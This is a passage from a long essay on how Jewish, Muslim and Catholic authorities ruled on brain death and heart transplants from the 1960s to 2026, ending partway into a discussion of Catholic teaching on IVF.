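At the end of the 1960s, Moshe Feinstein and Isser Yehuda Unterman called heart transplants a double murder, according to *Death and euthanasia in Jewish law*, a collection edited by Walter Jacob and Moshe Zemer. In their view, the surgeon killed both the donor, who was still alive when his heart was removed, and the recipient, who usually died soon after the operation. Unterman did not oppose all transplants, and had defended cornea grafts in the 1950s. The charge about the recipient rested on survival rates, so it could lapse if surgery improved, but the charge about the donor depended on how death is defined.

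In the 1980s Dan Michaeli, director general of the Israeli Health Ministry, asked the Chief Rabbinate for the position of Jewish law on heart transplants. The ministry was planning to authorise them at a single hospital, Hadassah in Jerusalem. The chief rabbis appointed a committee of rabbinic scholars, rabbis from different parts of the religious public and two physicians who specialised in medical halakha. The committee consulted specialists at Shaare Zedek, another Jerusalem hospital, on 12 August 1986 and at Hadassah on 7 October. The next day Hadassah submitted its protocol for establishing brain death.

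The rabbis were under some pressure to answer. In October, surgeons at Rambam Hospital in Haifa performed the country's first two liver transplants without rabbinical approval because the patients could not wait. By early November, both patients were in critical condition from infections. According to the news agency JTA, Hadassah said it was ready to transplant hearts and had held back only to comply with the rabbis' directives. Hadassah's head of cardiology had told the Rabbinate's advisers that about four patients a month were dying there whose only hope was a new heart. These patients clearly met Ezekiel Landau's eighteenth-century requirement that a dying patient be present.

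On 3 November 1986 the Chief Rabbinate Council of Israel voted unanimously to endorse the committee's recommendations. *Heart Transplants in Israel* (1986) begins with the old ruling that a heart transplant was a double murder and explains why the facts behind it had changed. About 80 per cent of recipients now survived at least a year, and about 70 per cent survived five years. The one-year figure matters legally because halakha distinguishes a brief remnant of life from lasting life, and rabbis commonly put the boundary at twelve months. A patient who accepted the operation was now exchanging a few weeks or months of life for a good chance of lasting life.

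The council also reported evidence that Feinstein had recently permitted a heart transplant in the United States. His son-in-law, Moshe Tendler, had said so in a letter to Hadassah's director in July 1986, after Feinstein's death that March, and the husband of Feinstein's granddaughter confirmed it. The council mentioned other leading rabbis who had advised heart patients to have a transplant. According to notes added to the text by the editor of the medical ethics journal Assia, one of them was Yitzchak Yaakov Weiss, who headed the court of a strict Haredi community in Jerusalem and had signed a letter for a patient raising money for an operation abroad. His signature is good evidence that he no longer regarded the operation as murder of the recipient, but much weaker evidence of his view about the donor.

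The council relied on the Talmud's case of the collapsed building (tractate Yoma, page 85) to show that the donor was dead. The sages disagreed about whether rescuers looking for signs of life must check as far as the nose or as far as the heart (in some manuscripts, the navel). Rav Papa, a later sage, explains that the two opinions differ only if the rescuers uncover the feet first. If they reach the head first and find no breath at the nose, everyone agrees that they need to check no further. In the nineteenth century Moses Sofer, the rabbi of Pressburg (now Bratislava), concluded from this passage that death depends on breathing having stopped, and the council followed him.

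A ventilator keeps air moving through a patient's nose, so doctors need another way to know that natural breathing has ended for good. The council reasoned that because the brainstem controls breathing, proof of total and irreversible damage to the brain, including the brainstem, is also proof that the patient will never breathe unaided again. Brain death thus served as evidence that the patient met the Talmud's criterion for death, the end of breathing. JTA reported at the time that the Rabbinate had apparently accepted the medical definition of death. That was true in practice, but the Rabbinate's reasoning still rested on the Talmud's criterion.

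The heartbeat remained a difficulty, and Assia's editor answered it from the Mishnah, the oldest layer of the Talmud, which compares the movements of a beheaded body to the twitching of a lizard's severed tail and does not count them as a sign of life. He added that neurologists estimated that even a beheaded person's heart could beat for hours or days if someone tied the blood vessels of the neck and ventilated the windpipe. Feinstein had also used the comparison to beheading, in a 1976 responsum to Tendler. Tendler had told him that doctors could inject a substance into the blood vessels and show that the brain no longer had any connection with the body. Feinstein replied that in such a case, with the brain already decayed, the patient was like someone who had lost his head. Rabbis have argued ever since about what he meant, and the editor conceded that parts of the responsum are hard to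 understand.

The council accepted Hadassah's protocol only after adding a test. Doctors had to know the cause of the injury, confirm that the patient did not breathe unaided, prove the damage to the brain by clinical examination, and find that the condition persisted for at least twelve hours of full intensive care. These requirements were close to ordinary practice, but the rabbis also wanted a measurement that did not depend on a doctor's judgement at the bedside. They chose the brainstem auditory evoked response, a hearing test in which doctors play clicks through earphones while electrodes record a series of electrical waves. The first wave comes from the auditory nerve, and the later ones arise as the signal travels through the brainstem. If only the first wave appears, the signal has not travelled beyond the nerve.

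Missing waves do not by themselves prove death, because a deaf patient or a loose wire would also produce none. Under the amended protocol, doctors therefore had to record the first wave before they could declare death. If they could not find it, they had to try again with an electrode passed through the eardrum, and then check the equipment on a healthy person nearby. If it still did not appear, they had to wait for the heart to stop. They also had to wait for the heart to stop if any later wave appeared, or if the patient had been deaf in both ears before the injury. The test had to be repeated at least twelve hours later.

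The remaining conditions concerned trust. A representative of the Chief Rabbinate had to be a full member of the team that declared death. The Health Ministry would appoint him from the Rabbinate's annual list, and Assia's editor understood that he would be a physician trained in halakha who did not answer to the hospital. The protocol required three other doctors and a unanimous decision, so this member could block any donation. The donor or the family had to consent in writing. The ministry had to issue regulations and set up a committee, with the Rabbinate taking part, to review every heart transplant in the country. The editor explained that a promise from the hospital would not be enough because some medical centres had kept the Rabbinate's limits only briefly after earlier agreements on in vitro fertilisation.

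The council restricted donors to accident victims and the operation to Hadassah. According to the editor, even if the council were wrong to count an accident victim who met the tests as dead, he would still count in halakha as at least a *terefah*, a person with a fatal injury. The editor adds that some rabbis thought this an additional ground for permission.

Heart transplants were forbidden in Israel until the ministry accepted the conditions. No law backed the ban, so it depended on Hadassah being willing to wait, which the surgeons in Haifa had not been. Israel did not pass a law on brain death until 2008.

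### Muslim jurists: dead, dying or neither

Road accidents made the question urgent in the Gulf. Grundmann (2004), in *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation*, reports that accidental deaths there rose by 250 per cent between 1971 and 1976, and by the early 1980s were three times the rate of most Western industrial states. About half of those who died had serious brainstem injuries. In 1981 Kuwaiti doctors asked the religious affairs ministry when they could turn off a respirator. According to Grundmann, the ministry allowed it once brain death had occurred, but withdrew the permission three years later because it doubted that the diagnosis was accurate. Padela and Rashid (2022), in *Islamic Perspectives on Death by Neurologic Criteria*, describe the 1981 answer differently, as a ruling that a patient remains alive as long as the heart and lungs work, even if a machine keeps them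 working. The two accounts are compatible if the ministry allowed doctors to stop treating a patient whom it still regarded as alive.

The Kuwait-based Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences discussed brain death at a symposium of about 80 scientists and religious scholars from 15 to 17 January 1985. The jurist al-Ashqar attached both Kuwaiti fatwas to his paper and put six questions about brain death to the physicians. Yasin argued that scripture does not specify the exact moment of death, so medical knowledge must be decisive, and that brain death is acceptable as death. Sharaf objected that nobody may declare a person dead while any sign of life remains, such as breathing or movement, whatever the doctors think of the brain. The Turkish scholar Mustafa Sabri thought brain death could not justify taking organs, since earlier jurists had declared death only when no doubt was left. Al-Ammari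 also thought the concept too doubtful, but saw no harm in switching off a machine that doctors judged useless. Other jurists soon also separated the decision to stop treatment from the declaration of death.

The symposium settled on an intermediate answer. Classical jurists had used a category called unstable life in homicide cases. If one man wounded another so badly that the victim was past saving and moved only by reflex, like an animal after slaughter, and a second man then stabbed him, jurists could hold the first attacker responsible for the death. The Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences placed brain-dead patients in this category. Some consequences of death, such as stopping the machines, could follow at once, while others had to wait until the heart and breathing had stopped. Much like the *terefah* in Jerusalem, the category lets jurists act on a fatal injury without being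 certain that the person has died. A few participants also suggested that the brain is the seat of the soul, but the meeting left that subject for another time.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy discussed life support in Jeddah in December 1985 but postponed its answer to the next session because several aspects remained unclear. In Resolution 7, *Life-Support Equipment* (1985), the council also asked its secretariat to gather the studies from Kuwait and give the members a clear summary.

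That session met in Amman from 11 to 16 October 1986, and the Academy's journal published the papers and debates. Grundmann's account of them shows how differently jurists and doctors saw the issue. Many jurists worried about what depends on the time of death: who inherits, when a widow may remarry, whether an attacker has committed murder, and when the family must bury the body. Some cited the Quranic story of the Companions of the Cave, who slept for centuries and woke, as a reason to doubt that an unconscious person is beyond recovery. Others suspected that doctors would diagnose carelessly to get organs. Al-Salami, a former mufti of Tunisia, said that a precise definition of death was long overdue because knowledge keeps advancing. Padela and Rashid nevertheless list him among the opponents of brain death, so he may have wanted a different definition.

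The doctors replied that the diagnosis was exact and the condition irreversible. They described how quickly the brain decays after brain death, how families suffer while a machine keeps a relative's heart beating, and how such patients occupy beds that others need. Two Jordanian physicians, al-Kurdi and al-Hijazi, brought a working paper with detailed safeguards, including the qualifications the diagnosing doctors should have. The doctors also spoke at length about the lives transplants could save. The benefit was real, but hearing about it can't have reassured colleagues who already suspected the doctors' motives.

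A majority of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's council sided with the doctors. Its Resolution 17, *Life-Support Equipment* (1986), rules that a person is legally dead, with all the consequences of death, when either of two signs appears. The first is a complete stop of the heart and breathing that physicians judge irreversible. The second is a complete stop of all brain functions that specialists judge irreversible, and the Arabic text also requires that the brain has begun to decompose. Doctors may then remove the machines, even if the machines are still keeping an organ such as the heart working.

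Padela and colleagues find this wording hard to apply. The medical experts had unanimously supported the brainstem criterion, yet the jurists referred to the brain's functions generally. Padela and colleagues quote the ruling as covering "vital" functions, and ask which functions are vital and who decides. The Arabic text omits "vital" and refers to all functions of the brain, so that question does not arise. The harder question is whether bedside tests can establish that all functions have stopped, since they do not examine every function and some parts of the brain may go on working in patients who meet them. Some jurists had likened the brain-dead to the beheaded, as Feinstein did. Padela and colleagues object that the comparison is medically false because parts of the brain may still be working.

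The requirement of decomposition is even stranger, because no protocol asks doctors to check for it. Doing so would take a sample of brain tissue, and the closest available test, of blood flow, is optional. The doctors in Amman had stressed the brain's rapid decay to convince sceptics that brain death was final, and the drafters probably turned that reassurance into a requirement. A hospital that applied the text literally could not diagnose brain death, but in practice doctors have read the clause as describing what happens to the brain anyway.

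The members kept arguing after the vote. When the Academy discussed transplants in Jeddah in February 1988, the Saudi-based physician Muhammad al-Bar said there was a consensus on brain death. Other participants contradicted him and repeated their doubts, and they also said they feared that wider transplantation would feed an international trade in organs. The council left its criteria for death unchanged.

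By then the Muslim World League council had given a different answer. Meeting in Mecca from 17 to 21 October 1987, it considered oral and written evidence from the Saudi health ministry and specialists, as well as the Academy's resolution of the year before. The council's Arabic text allows doctors to remove life support if all brain functions have permanently stopped and a committee of three specialists agrees that the loss is irreversible. But nobody may declare the patient legally dead until the heart and breathing have completely stopped after the machines are off. Grundmann notes that the Mecca council, unlike the Academy, did not publish its deliberations, so we cannot tell which arguments persuaded its members.

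*Islamic ethical perspectives on life sustaining treatments* explains that the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy and the Muslim World League council disagreed about the definition of death, but all accepted that doctors may stop life support for a brain-dead patient. The disagreement doesn't affect a family deciding whether to continue treatment, but it can make a large difference to an heir. Suppose specialists diagnose brain death in a man on Monday, his father dies on Tuesday, and doctors remove the ventilator on Wednesday. Under the Academy's ruling, the son died first and inherits nothing from his father. Under the Muslim World League council's ruling, he outlived his father and inherits a share, which then passes to his own heirs.

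The difference also matters to surgeons, who cannot take a beating heart under the Mecca ruling. Grundmann thinks this is why later writers on transplantation mostly ignored that ruling and cited the Academy's. Their choice gave some readers the impression that Muslim scholars agreed.

Jordan's fatwa board, the Board of Iftaa', adopted the Academy's position on 22 June 1988 and added much of the detail it lacked. The board's *When is a Patient Considered Dead* (1988) requires doctors to exclude other causes of coma, show that the brainstem reflexes and breathing are absent, and obtain a flat recording of the brain's activity, all in a fully equipped hospital. At least three specialists must agree, and none of them may have a quarrel with the patient. The time of death is the moment they sign, which gives heirs and widows a definite date. The board kept the Academy's clause about decomposition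 without explaining how to test for it. Two members recorded reservations, one of them Nooh al-Qodat, the mufti of the Jordanian armed forces, who considered a patient alive while any sign of life was present.

### The Vatican: from an open question to conditional acceptance

Pius XII had left the definition of death to doctors, and in the 1980s the Vatican asked them for one. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences hosted a working group in Rome from 19 to 21 October 1985 on the artificial prolongation of life and the determination of death. John Paul II (1985) welcomed its members on the last day in *Address of Pope John Paul II to the Scientists*.

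The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Conclusions of the Working Group* (1985) defined a dead person as one who has irreversibly lost all capacity to integrate and coordinate the physical and mental functions of the body. It named two situations in which this has happened: the irreversible end of spontaneous heartbeat and breathing, and the irreversible end of all brain function. It called brain death "the true criterion" because it soon follows when the heart and breathing stop. A year later, the rabbis in Jerusalem reasoned in the opposite direction, holding that the loss of brain function mattered because it ended breathing.

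The group wanted doctors to confirm that the brain was inactive by obtaining a flat electroencephalogram at least twice within six hours. It approved of ventilating a brain-dead body to preserve the organs for transplantation, provided that doctors respected the donor's last wishes or had the relatives' consent. It also held that doctors may withdraw treatment that cannot benefit a patient but must continue care, including feeding. The pope did not adopt these conclusions.

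The Academy held a second meeting in December 1989, this time with the doctrinal office. In his address to the participants on 14 December, *Vaststellen van hersendood en de relatie met de dood van de mens*, John Paul II (1989) treated the question as still open. He described a "tragic dilemma" in which one patient urgently needs an organ and the possible donor lies in the next bed, perhaps not yet dead. Without certainty, he said, there was a real possibility that the surgeon would end a living person's life, which no benefit to another person could justify. He asked scientists to keep looking for the exact moment and the indisputable sign of death. He asked moralists and theologians to think through situations that nobody had faced before, and warned them against accepting false principles to solve a hard case.

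John Paul II answered on 29 August 2000, in a speech to the Transplantation Society's congress in Rome. About 4,000 specialists heard him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pope Backs Organ Donation but Not Cell Cloning*. In the *Address of the Holy Father John Paul II* (2000), he started from the rule that surgeons may take an organ such as the heart only from someone who is certainly dead. He said that medicine can observe only the biological signs of death, not the soul's departure, so the criteria of death are a secure way to establish that a person has died, but not to fix the exact moment.

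With this he dropped his 1989 demand that scientists identify the exact moment of death, and asked only for a reliable sign that it had passed. The neurological criterion could be such a sign, because the complete and irreversible end of all activity in the cerebrum, cerebellum and brainstem shows that the body can no longer work as an integrated whole. He said that the criterion, "if rigorously applied, does not seem to conflict" with a sound understanding of the human person. A health worker responsible for declaring death could rely on it to reach moral certainty, which Catholic teaching considers necessary and sufficient for acting rightly. This also met Pius XII's rule for doubtful cases, since a doctor who has moral certainty no longer has to presume that the patient is alive. Surgeons could then take organs if the donor or the donor's legitimate representatives had consented.

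John Paul II worded his approval cautiously. He said that the Church "does not make technical decisions" and only compares medical findings with its own understanding of the person, so his approval depended on those findings. He left doctors to judge what counts as rigorous, and he named the whole brain, although many hospitals tested only the brainstem. He gave the ruling in a speech to a congress, not in an encyclical or through the doctrinal office. In February 2005 he returned to the signs of death in a letter to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences (Vatican, 2005).

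## Brain death: the disputes that stayed open

By 2000 the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy and John Paul II had all accepted brain death on certain conditions, but the dispute continued in all three traditions. Doctors learned that some brain-dead patients keep more brain function than the rulings allowed for. Scholars still interpreted the same texts differently, and many believers suspected that doctors had redefined death to obtain organs. More expert advice could resolve much of the dispute about medical evidence. It can do less to settle disagreements over the texts, and it may increase the distrust if the experts work in transplantation.

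### Jewish law: the heartbeat and the headless ewe

Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a Jerusalem rabbi whose rulings were influential well beyond his own Haredi community, held that a person is alive until the heart stops, and he kept this view after the Chief Rabbinate's 1986 ruling. According to JTA, he was also concerned that doctors tested much of the brain but not all of it, and he asked for proof that the whole brain had stopped working.

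He also argued from pregnancy. The Talmud teaches that when a pregnant woman dies a natural death, the fetus dies first. Doctors had delivered living babies from brain-dead women on ventilators, so it seemed to follow that these women were still alive.

In the early 1990s, doctors from the Hebrew University tried to answer him with an experiment. They decapitated a pregnant ewe, kept her heart beating artificially, and delivered a healthy lamb by caesarean section 30 minutes later. The headless ewe was plainly dead, so neither a beating heart nor a living fetus could prove that the mother was alive. The experiment drew on a comparison that Feinstein and others had made between brain death and beheading.

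The experiment partly changed Auerbach's view. JTA reported that he now classed a brain-dead person as a *gosses*, someone in the process of dying. Halakha treats a gosses as alive and forbids anyone to hasten his death, so Auerbach still would not allow surgeons to take an organ. He accepted, however, that such a patient gives up his claim to a ventilator when there are too few machines. The doctors knew that the ewe had lost her whole brain because they had removed it, but Auerbach doubted that hospital tests could show the same of a patient. The doctors planned further experiments to address that doubt.

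In the United States, the Rabbinical Council of America accepted brain death in the early 1990s. It relied on Moshe Tendler, who taught biology and Jewish law at Yeshiva University and drew on the rulings of his father-in-law, Feinstein. In 2010 the council's committee on halakha, led by Asher Bush, sent members a 110-page study that attacked the medical and legal grounds for that policy, as Mandel reported in the Jerusalem Post.

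The study provoked strong reactions, and in January 2011 the council's officers announced that the council took "no official position" and had meant the study only as a guide for members. They named Hershel Schachter, Mordechai Willig and J. David Bleich among the authorities who reject brain death, and Gedalia Schwartz, Tendler and the Chief Rabbinate among those who accept it. Each rabbi was to decide for himself after study and consultation. The council did not forbid what it had allowed, but a family could now get either answer from a rabbi in good standing.

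Tendler told Mandel that the committee's errors were too gross to be accidental, and he wanted an apology. Robert Berman, of the Halachic Organ Donor Society, wanted the council to withdraw the study, correct it and reissue it. Correcting medical mistakes might have improved the study, but Schachter and Bleich would still have disagreed with Tendler about the law.

At about the same time, Britain's chief rabbi, Jonathan Sacks, and his rabbinical court, the London Beth Din, reached the opposite conclusion, ruling that in halakha "cardio-respiratory death is definitive". They acknowledged that some poskim accept brainstem death, but claimed that most poskim worldwide agreed with their ruling. They told families to consult a competent halakhic authority. They also rejected donor cards, even those described as halakhic, because the national register could not record halakhic conditions.

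BioEdge's *Heated debate over Jewish organ transplants* explains that under this ruling an observant Jew could still donate kidneys, a liver or corneas, but not a heart or lungs. The British Medical Association called for an urgent meeting because 66 per cent of donations in 2010 had come from brain-dead donors. Tendler accused the judges of sentencing patients on the waiting list to death. Sacks then conceded that people could reasonably disagree about whether a brain-dead patient is alive.

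Berman raised a harder objection. The court discouraged Jews from donating after brain death but did not forbid them to accept organs from brain-dead gentiles. If a brain-dead Jew is alive, he asked, why not a brain-dead gentile? A defender could reply that surgeons will take the organ no matter who receives it, so the recipient does not cause the death. That may absolve the individual patient, but the community still benefits from an act it considers killing. Berman added that Nachum Rabinovitch, the rabbi who had ordained Sacks, carried a donor card from Berman's society.

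### Islam: the campaign to revise the 1986 resolution

Muslim councils disagree about whether a brain-dead patient is already dead but agree that doctors may stop the machines. *Islamic ethical perspectives on life sustaining treatments* explains why. Councils that consider the patient dead see no life to sustain, while those that consider him alive accept that he is dying and cannot return to stable life. A few individual scholars object because they think that calling a condition irreversible ignores God's power to heal. The majority reply that medical treatment is normally permitted rather than obligatory, and that the Quran and Sunna encourage people to act on reliable medical knowledge.

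The dispute therefore matters most for organ donation, and critics have attacked the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 1986 resolution on that point. Rady and Verheijde (2012), in *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, accept that the jurists used the best evidence of their day, but argue that the resolution should change because the evidence has changed.

The resolution's conditions include the total loss of brain function and the start of decomposition. Rady and Verheijde compare them with the American Academy of Neurology's 2010 guideline, which doctors in many countries follow. Some patients who meet the guideline still have electrical activity in the cortex. In one series, pathologists found that 60 per cent of donors had a brainstem that was normal or only minimally damaged by lack of blood. Surgeons may therefore be taking organs from people who are not dead by the academy's own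 definition.

This is a strong argument about the wording. The tissue findings are better evidence against decomposition than against loss of function, since cells can stop working before a microscope shows the damage. Rady and Verheijde also reproduce a list of things some brain-dead patients' bodies can do, including heal wounds, fight infection, carry a pregnancy and go through puberty. These facts challenge the idea that the body has stopped working as a whole, but they don't contradict the resolution, which expressly allows for organs kept working by machines.

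The academy could answer the first criticism by deleting the clause on decomposition and naming the tests it accepts. But Rady and Verheijde also want Muslims to return to a single biological definition of death, which they find in the Quran.

Rady and Verheijde (2016) wrote *A Response to the Legitimacy of Brain Death in Islam* in reply to the scholar Miller, who had repeated the common view that neither the Quran nor the Sunna defines death precisely. They cite verses in which unbelievers ask how God can revive people who have become "dust and bones", and infer that death means biological disintegration. They add that the Quran calls death a certainty, so doctors may not rely on conjecture. The first inference is weak because the verses are about resurrection and describe remains long after death. Muslims also usually bury their dead within a day, which they could not do if they had to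 wait for the body to disintegrate.

The Jordanian theologian Muhammad Na'im Yasin, who had defended brain death at the 1985 Kuwait symposium, read the tradition the other way. In *Can Neuroscience Aid in Establishing an Islamic View of Death?*, Mansur Ali (2022) reconstructs his argument. Yasin began with the fourteenth-century theologian Ibn al-Qayyim, who taught that the soul pervades the organs, gives them sensation and movement, and departs when they can no longer respond to it. Neuroscience shows that sensation and voluntary movement depend on the brain. Yasin concluded that when the brain is destroyed, the body can no longer respond to the soul, so the soul has left.

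Yasin's second premise depends on neuroscience, so more research could strengthen or weaken it. But his first premise is a choice among medieval opinions, as Ali makes clear. Al-Ghazali, for instance, described the soul as spreading from the heart through the pulsing vessels, which better supports those who define death by the heartbeat. Muslim theologians also disagreed about whether death is merely the absence of life or something in its own right. On the first view, any remaining biological function might show that the soul is still present, while on the second, a person could be dead even though some organs still work.

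Official acceptance of brain death did not always govern practice. Jordan's fatwa board recognised brain death in 1988. According to a report in Der Spiegel that Ali recounts, doctors in the United States diagnosed King Hussein as brain-dead on 5 February 1999, and he was flown home on a ventilator. Doctors withdrew it two days later, after foreign dignitaries had arrived, and registered his death only once his heartbeat and breathing had stopped. The later date was convenient because burial should follow death quickly and the dignitaries had needed time to arrive.

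### Catholicism: how much of the brain is "all"?

John Paul II's approval of brain death in 2000 depended on medical findings, which Catholic critics could still contest. In February 2005 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences held a meeting on the signs of death at which several speakers argued that brain-dead patients are alive. The academy did not publish the proceedings, and some of the critics published their papers in a separate book. In September 2006 the academy held a second meeting, with neurologists in the majority, and it later published a statement defending brain death. The second group had more of the relevant expertise, but the academy's failure to publish the first set of papers gave the critics a grievance that medical evidence could not resolve.

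In 2008 Benedict XVI praised organ donation but took no side on whether brain-dead donors are dead, according to BioEdge's *Pope endorses organ transplants*. He said that where doctors lack certainty, "the principle of precaution must prevail". Both sides could accept that rule, because they disagreed about whether doctors had certainty.

Since 2023 the argument has centred on the hypothalamus, a region of the brain that helps regulate temperature, sleep and the balance of salt and water. US model law requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain". The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts the model law, considered replacing this with permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes. In a joint submission, the National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US bishops' conference (2023) objected that doctors could then declare patients legally dead who were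 biologically alive. They added that doctors were already failing to test the hypothalamus, so current practice might not meet John Paul II's standard.

The commission paused its revision in September 2023. Less than three weeks later, the American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies issued guidelines that allow doctors to declare brain death even if the brain is still regulating hormones. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Integrity in the Determination of Brain Death* (2024) says that roughly half of patients who otherwise qualify as brain dead have a working hypothalamus. The Center, which advises Catholic hospitals, concluded that Catholics can never accept a "partial brain death standard", but said experts still had to work out what testing would be sufficient.

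The evidence comes mainly from hormones. Without signals from the hypothalamus, the kidneys usually pass large amounts of dilute urine. *Catholics United on Brain Death and Organ Donation* (Eble, Di Camillo and Colosi, 2024) reports that 50 per cent of patients declared brain-dead do not have this disorder, and that as many as 84 per cent lack the thyroid deficiency that a failed hypothalamus would cause. The second figure may be less reliable, because thyroid hormone stays in the blood for days.

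More than 150 people endorsed the statement by Eble and colleagues, including some who accept brain death in principle and some who do not. They agreed that current tests cannot provide moral certainty of death, and advised most Catholics to refuse organ donation and carry a card saying so. Eble and colleagues argue that most vital organ donors "can be presumed alive". If the tests are inadequate, this presumption follows from the rule of precaution for doubtful cases, but it does not show that the donors were alive.

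Whether the tests are inadequate depends partly on what John Paul II meant. He spoke of the end of "all brain activity", which includes activity in the hypothalamus. But Eble and colleagues acknowledge that the American neurologists' 1995 guideline already allowed for hormonal function, so the practice he cautiously accepted in 2000 allowed for it. He may have known this and thought it unimportant, or his advisers may not have told him. Supporters of brain death who met at the Catholic University of America in 2014 wrote that it would be a "matter of grave concern" if patients who met the criteria turned out to keep significant hypothalamic function.

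Other Catholic authorities had deferred to the doctors. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Brain Death* (2019) opens with the US bishops' directive that physicians should determine death by "responsible and commonly accepted scientific criteria". Catholic News Agency's *New essay explains Church teaching on 'brain death,' organ donation* reported that the center's former head, John Haas, had argued that confusion about brain death was leading some people to forbid donations that the Church allows. *Brain death coverage in Catholic media*, from LifeSource, an organ-donation organisation with an obvious interest, describes a reply from the side of the bishops' health care subcommittee, saying that the critics do not represent official teaching and give grieving families false hope.

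Critics have continued to object. Catholic World Report's *Can unity on the issue of brain death be achieved among Catholics* (2025) called on the US bishops to write moral certainty into their directives. By July that year, the same magazine had published *Now is the time to end organ harvesting from "dead" donors* (2025), which demanded an immediate halt to the practice. A more moderate article, *Brain Death, Moral Certainty, and the Ethics of Organ Donation* (January 2026), treats the Church's acceptance of brain death as provisional and recommends "cautious generosity".

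In Poland, where the law presumes consent to donation unless a person has objected, the bishops' bioethics experts backed transplantation on 9 September 2026. According to Gość Niedzielny's *Oddanie narządu do transplantacji jest świadectwem miłości bliźniego* (2026), they told doctors to use medical criteria to diagnose brain death and never to hasten a death to obtain organs. DEON.pl's *Czy katolik może zostać dawcą organów?* (2026) presented the statement, signed by Bishop Józef Wróbel, as settling Catholics' doubts.

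Two weeks later the Dominican Jacek Norkowski attacked it in an interview with the conservative outlet PCh24.pl, *Śmierć mózgową wymyślono, żeby pobierać organy od pacjentów* (2026). The Polish experts had relied on John Paul II for the claim that a correct diagnosis gives moral certainty. Norkowski replied that a pope's authority cannot replace scientific authority, and that the pope had reopened the discussion in his 2005 letter to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. He also claimed that many patients had recovered after a diagnosis of brain death. If so, doctors had misdiagnosed them, because brain death is irreversible by definition. That would be a serious problem with the testing, but it would not show that a correctly diagnosed patient is alive.

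### What more expert advice could settle

The dispute about the hypothalamus is the easiest for experts to narrow. Doctors can measure hormones and urine, and a hospital could refuse to declare brain death while the hypothalamus still works. That would satisfy many Catholics who accept brain death in principle, but Eble and colleagues estimate that it would reduce the number of brain-dead donors by at least half. They see little prospect of change soon, since the last two revisions of the American guidelines for adults took 15 and 13 years.

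New evidence can also reopen questions that seemed settled. Rabbis and jurists who do not consider a person dead until the heart stops can accept donation after circulatory death (DCD), in which surgeons wait for that to happen. But Rady and Verheijde note that doctors then wait only two to five minutes, while hearts have restarted unaided after 10 to 15. Most known cases followed attempts at resuscitation, which donors do not receive, so the risk to donors is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. The objection that doctors could still restart the heart is harder to dismiss, and some donor hearts do beat again in another patient. In November 2026, *The Church should reject DCD as death criteria prior to organ harvesting*, in The Catholic Herald, applied the demand for certainty to these donors as well.

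Experts can refute a textual argument that depends on a false fact, as the lamb experiment showed, but they cannot tell a rabbi whether the Talmud's rescuers were looking for breath or for life in general, or tell a Muslim which medieval account of the soul to adopt. An authority could settle some of these questions by decree. A pope could say whether "all brain activity" includes hormones, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy could amend its resolution by a majority vote, though rival councils would remain free to disagree. Jewish law has no body whose vote would bind both Auerbach's followers and Tendler's.

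Distrust has a basis in the history of the diagnosis. Joseph Murray, the surgeon behind the 1954 Boston kidney transplant, sat on the Harvard committee that proposed brain death. In a letter to the chairman, quoted by Rady and Verheijde, he gave most importance to the question "Can society afford to lose organs that are now being buried?" But Eelco Wijdicks, the historian they rely on, concluded that transplantation was not the committee's main motive. Rady and Verheijde also quote al-Bar, a Saudi-based physician who had taken part in the Jeddah debates, as writing that it was "a pity to waste such candidate cadavers". Eble and colleagues point to a present-day conflict of interest, since American organ procurement organisations earn more when they recover more organs.

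Motives, good or bad, do not show whether brain-dead patients are alive. But doubts about motives explain why further assurances from transplant doctors persuade so few sceptics.

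## In vitro fertilisation: what was allowed, what was forbidden and what was withdrawn

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Treatment usually begins with hormone injections that make a woman's ovaries ripen several eggs. A doctor removes the eggs with a needle, the man provides sperm, usually by masturbating, and an embryologist combines them in a dish. After a few days the doctor places one or more embryos in the womb, and the clinic freezes or discards the rest. Religious authorities have ruled on how the man may produce the sperm, whether conception may happen outside the body, and what may be done with the spare embryos. They have argued most about third-party reproduction, in which the sperm, egg, embryo or womb comes from someone outside the couple.

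### Catholicism: conception and the marital act

The Catholic Church objected to in vitro fertilisation long before it worked. In 1897 the Holy Office, as the Vatican's doctrinal office was then called, ruled against artificial insemination. Pius XII told Catholic doctors in 1949 that this applied even when the sperm was the husband's, although a doctor could help intercourse achieve its purpose. On 19 May 1956 he told a congress on infertility that attempts to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory were "immoral and absolutely illicit".

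Albino Luciani, the patriarch of Venice, did not join the bishops who condemned the first IVF birth. He had doubts about the technique, but he sent the baby his good wishes and declined to blame her parents, saying they might have acted in good conscience. Weeks later he became Pope John Paul I, and he died after 33 days in office without ruling on IVF.

*Donum Vitae* (1987), an instruction from the doctrinal office, sets out the full Catholic argument. It forbids donor sperm, donor eggs and surrogacy because they bring a third person into a marriage and deny the child parents who conceived, carried and raised it. It also requires doctors to treat an embryo as a person from conception, which rules out discarding embryos or experimenting on them. These objections do not apply to a married couple who use their own sperm and eggs and have every embryo transferred, so the instruction gives three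 other arguments against IVF in that case.

The first argument comes from Paul VI's encyclical against contraception, *Humanae Vitae*. Intercourse between spouses both unites them and is open to new life, and people may not deliberately separate these two aspects. IVF separates them, as contraception does, because it produces a child without intercourse. The second argument is that spouses give themselves to each other in body and spirit, so a child should come from an act that involves both. The third concerns equality. If technicians bring a child into existence, its origin resembles manufacture, and it starts life in the power of people who can inspect and reject it. The instruction concludes that medicine may assist the marital act but may not replace it. It concedes that IVF within a marriage is less wrong than conception with a donor, and adds that parents must welcome any child, however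 conceived.

The American Jesuit Richard McCormick, who had served on a US government board that found IVF ethically acceptable in 1979, thought the first argument was too strict in judging each act on its own. He held that a couple's marriage as a whole can be both loving and fruitful, and that a child conceived in a dish can still come from that love. *Donum Vitae* anticipates this objection and replies that the couple's other acts of intercourse do not make up for conceiving the child without one. Catholics had already had the same argument about contraception, and a reader's view of *Humanae Vitae* will mostly determine their view of this dispute.

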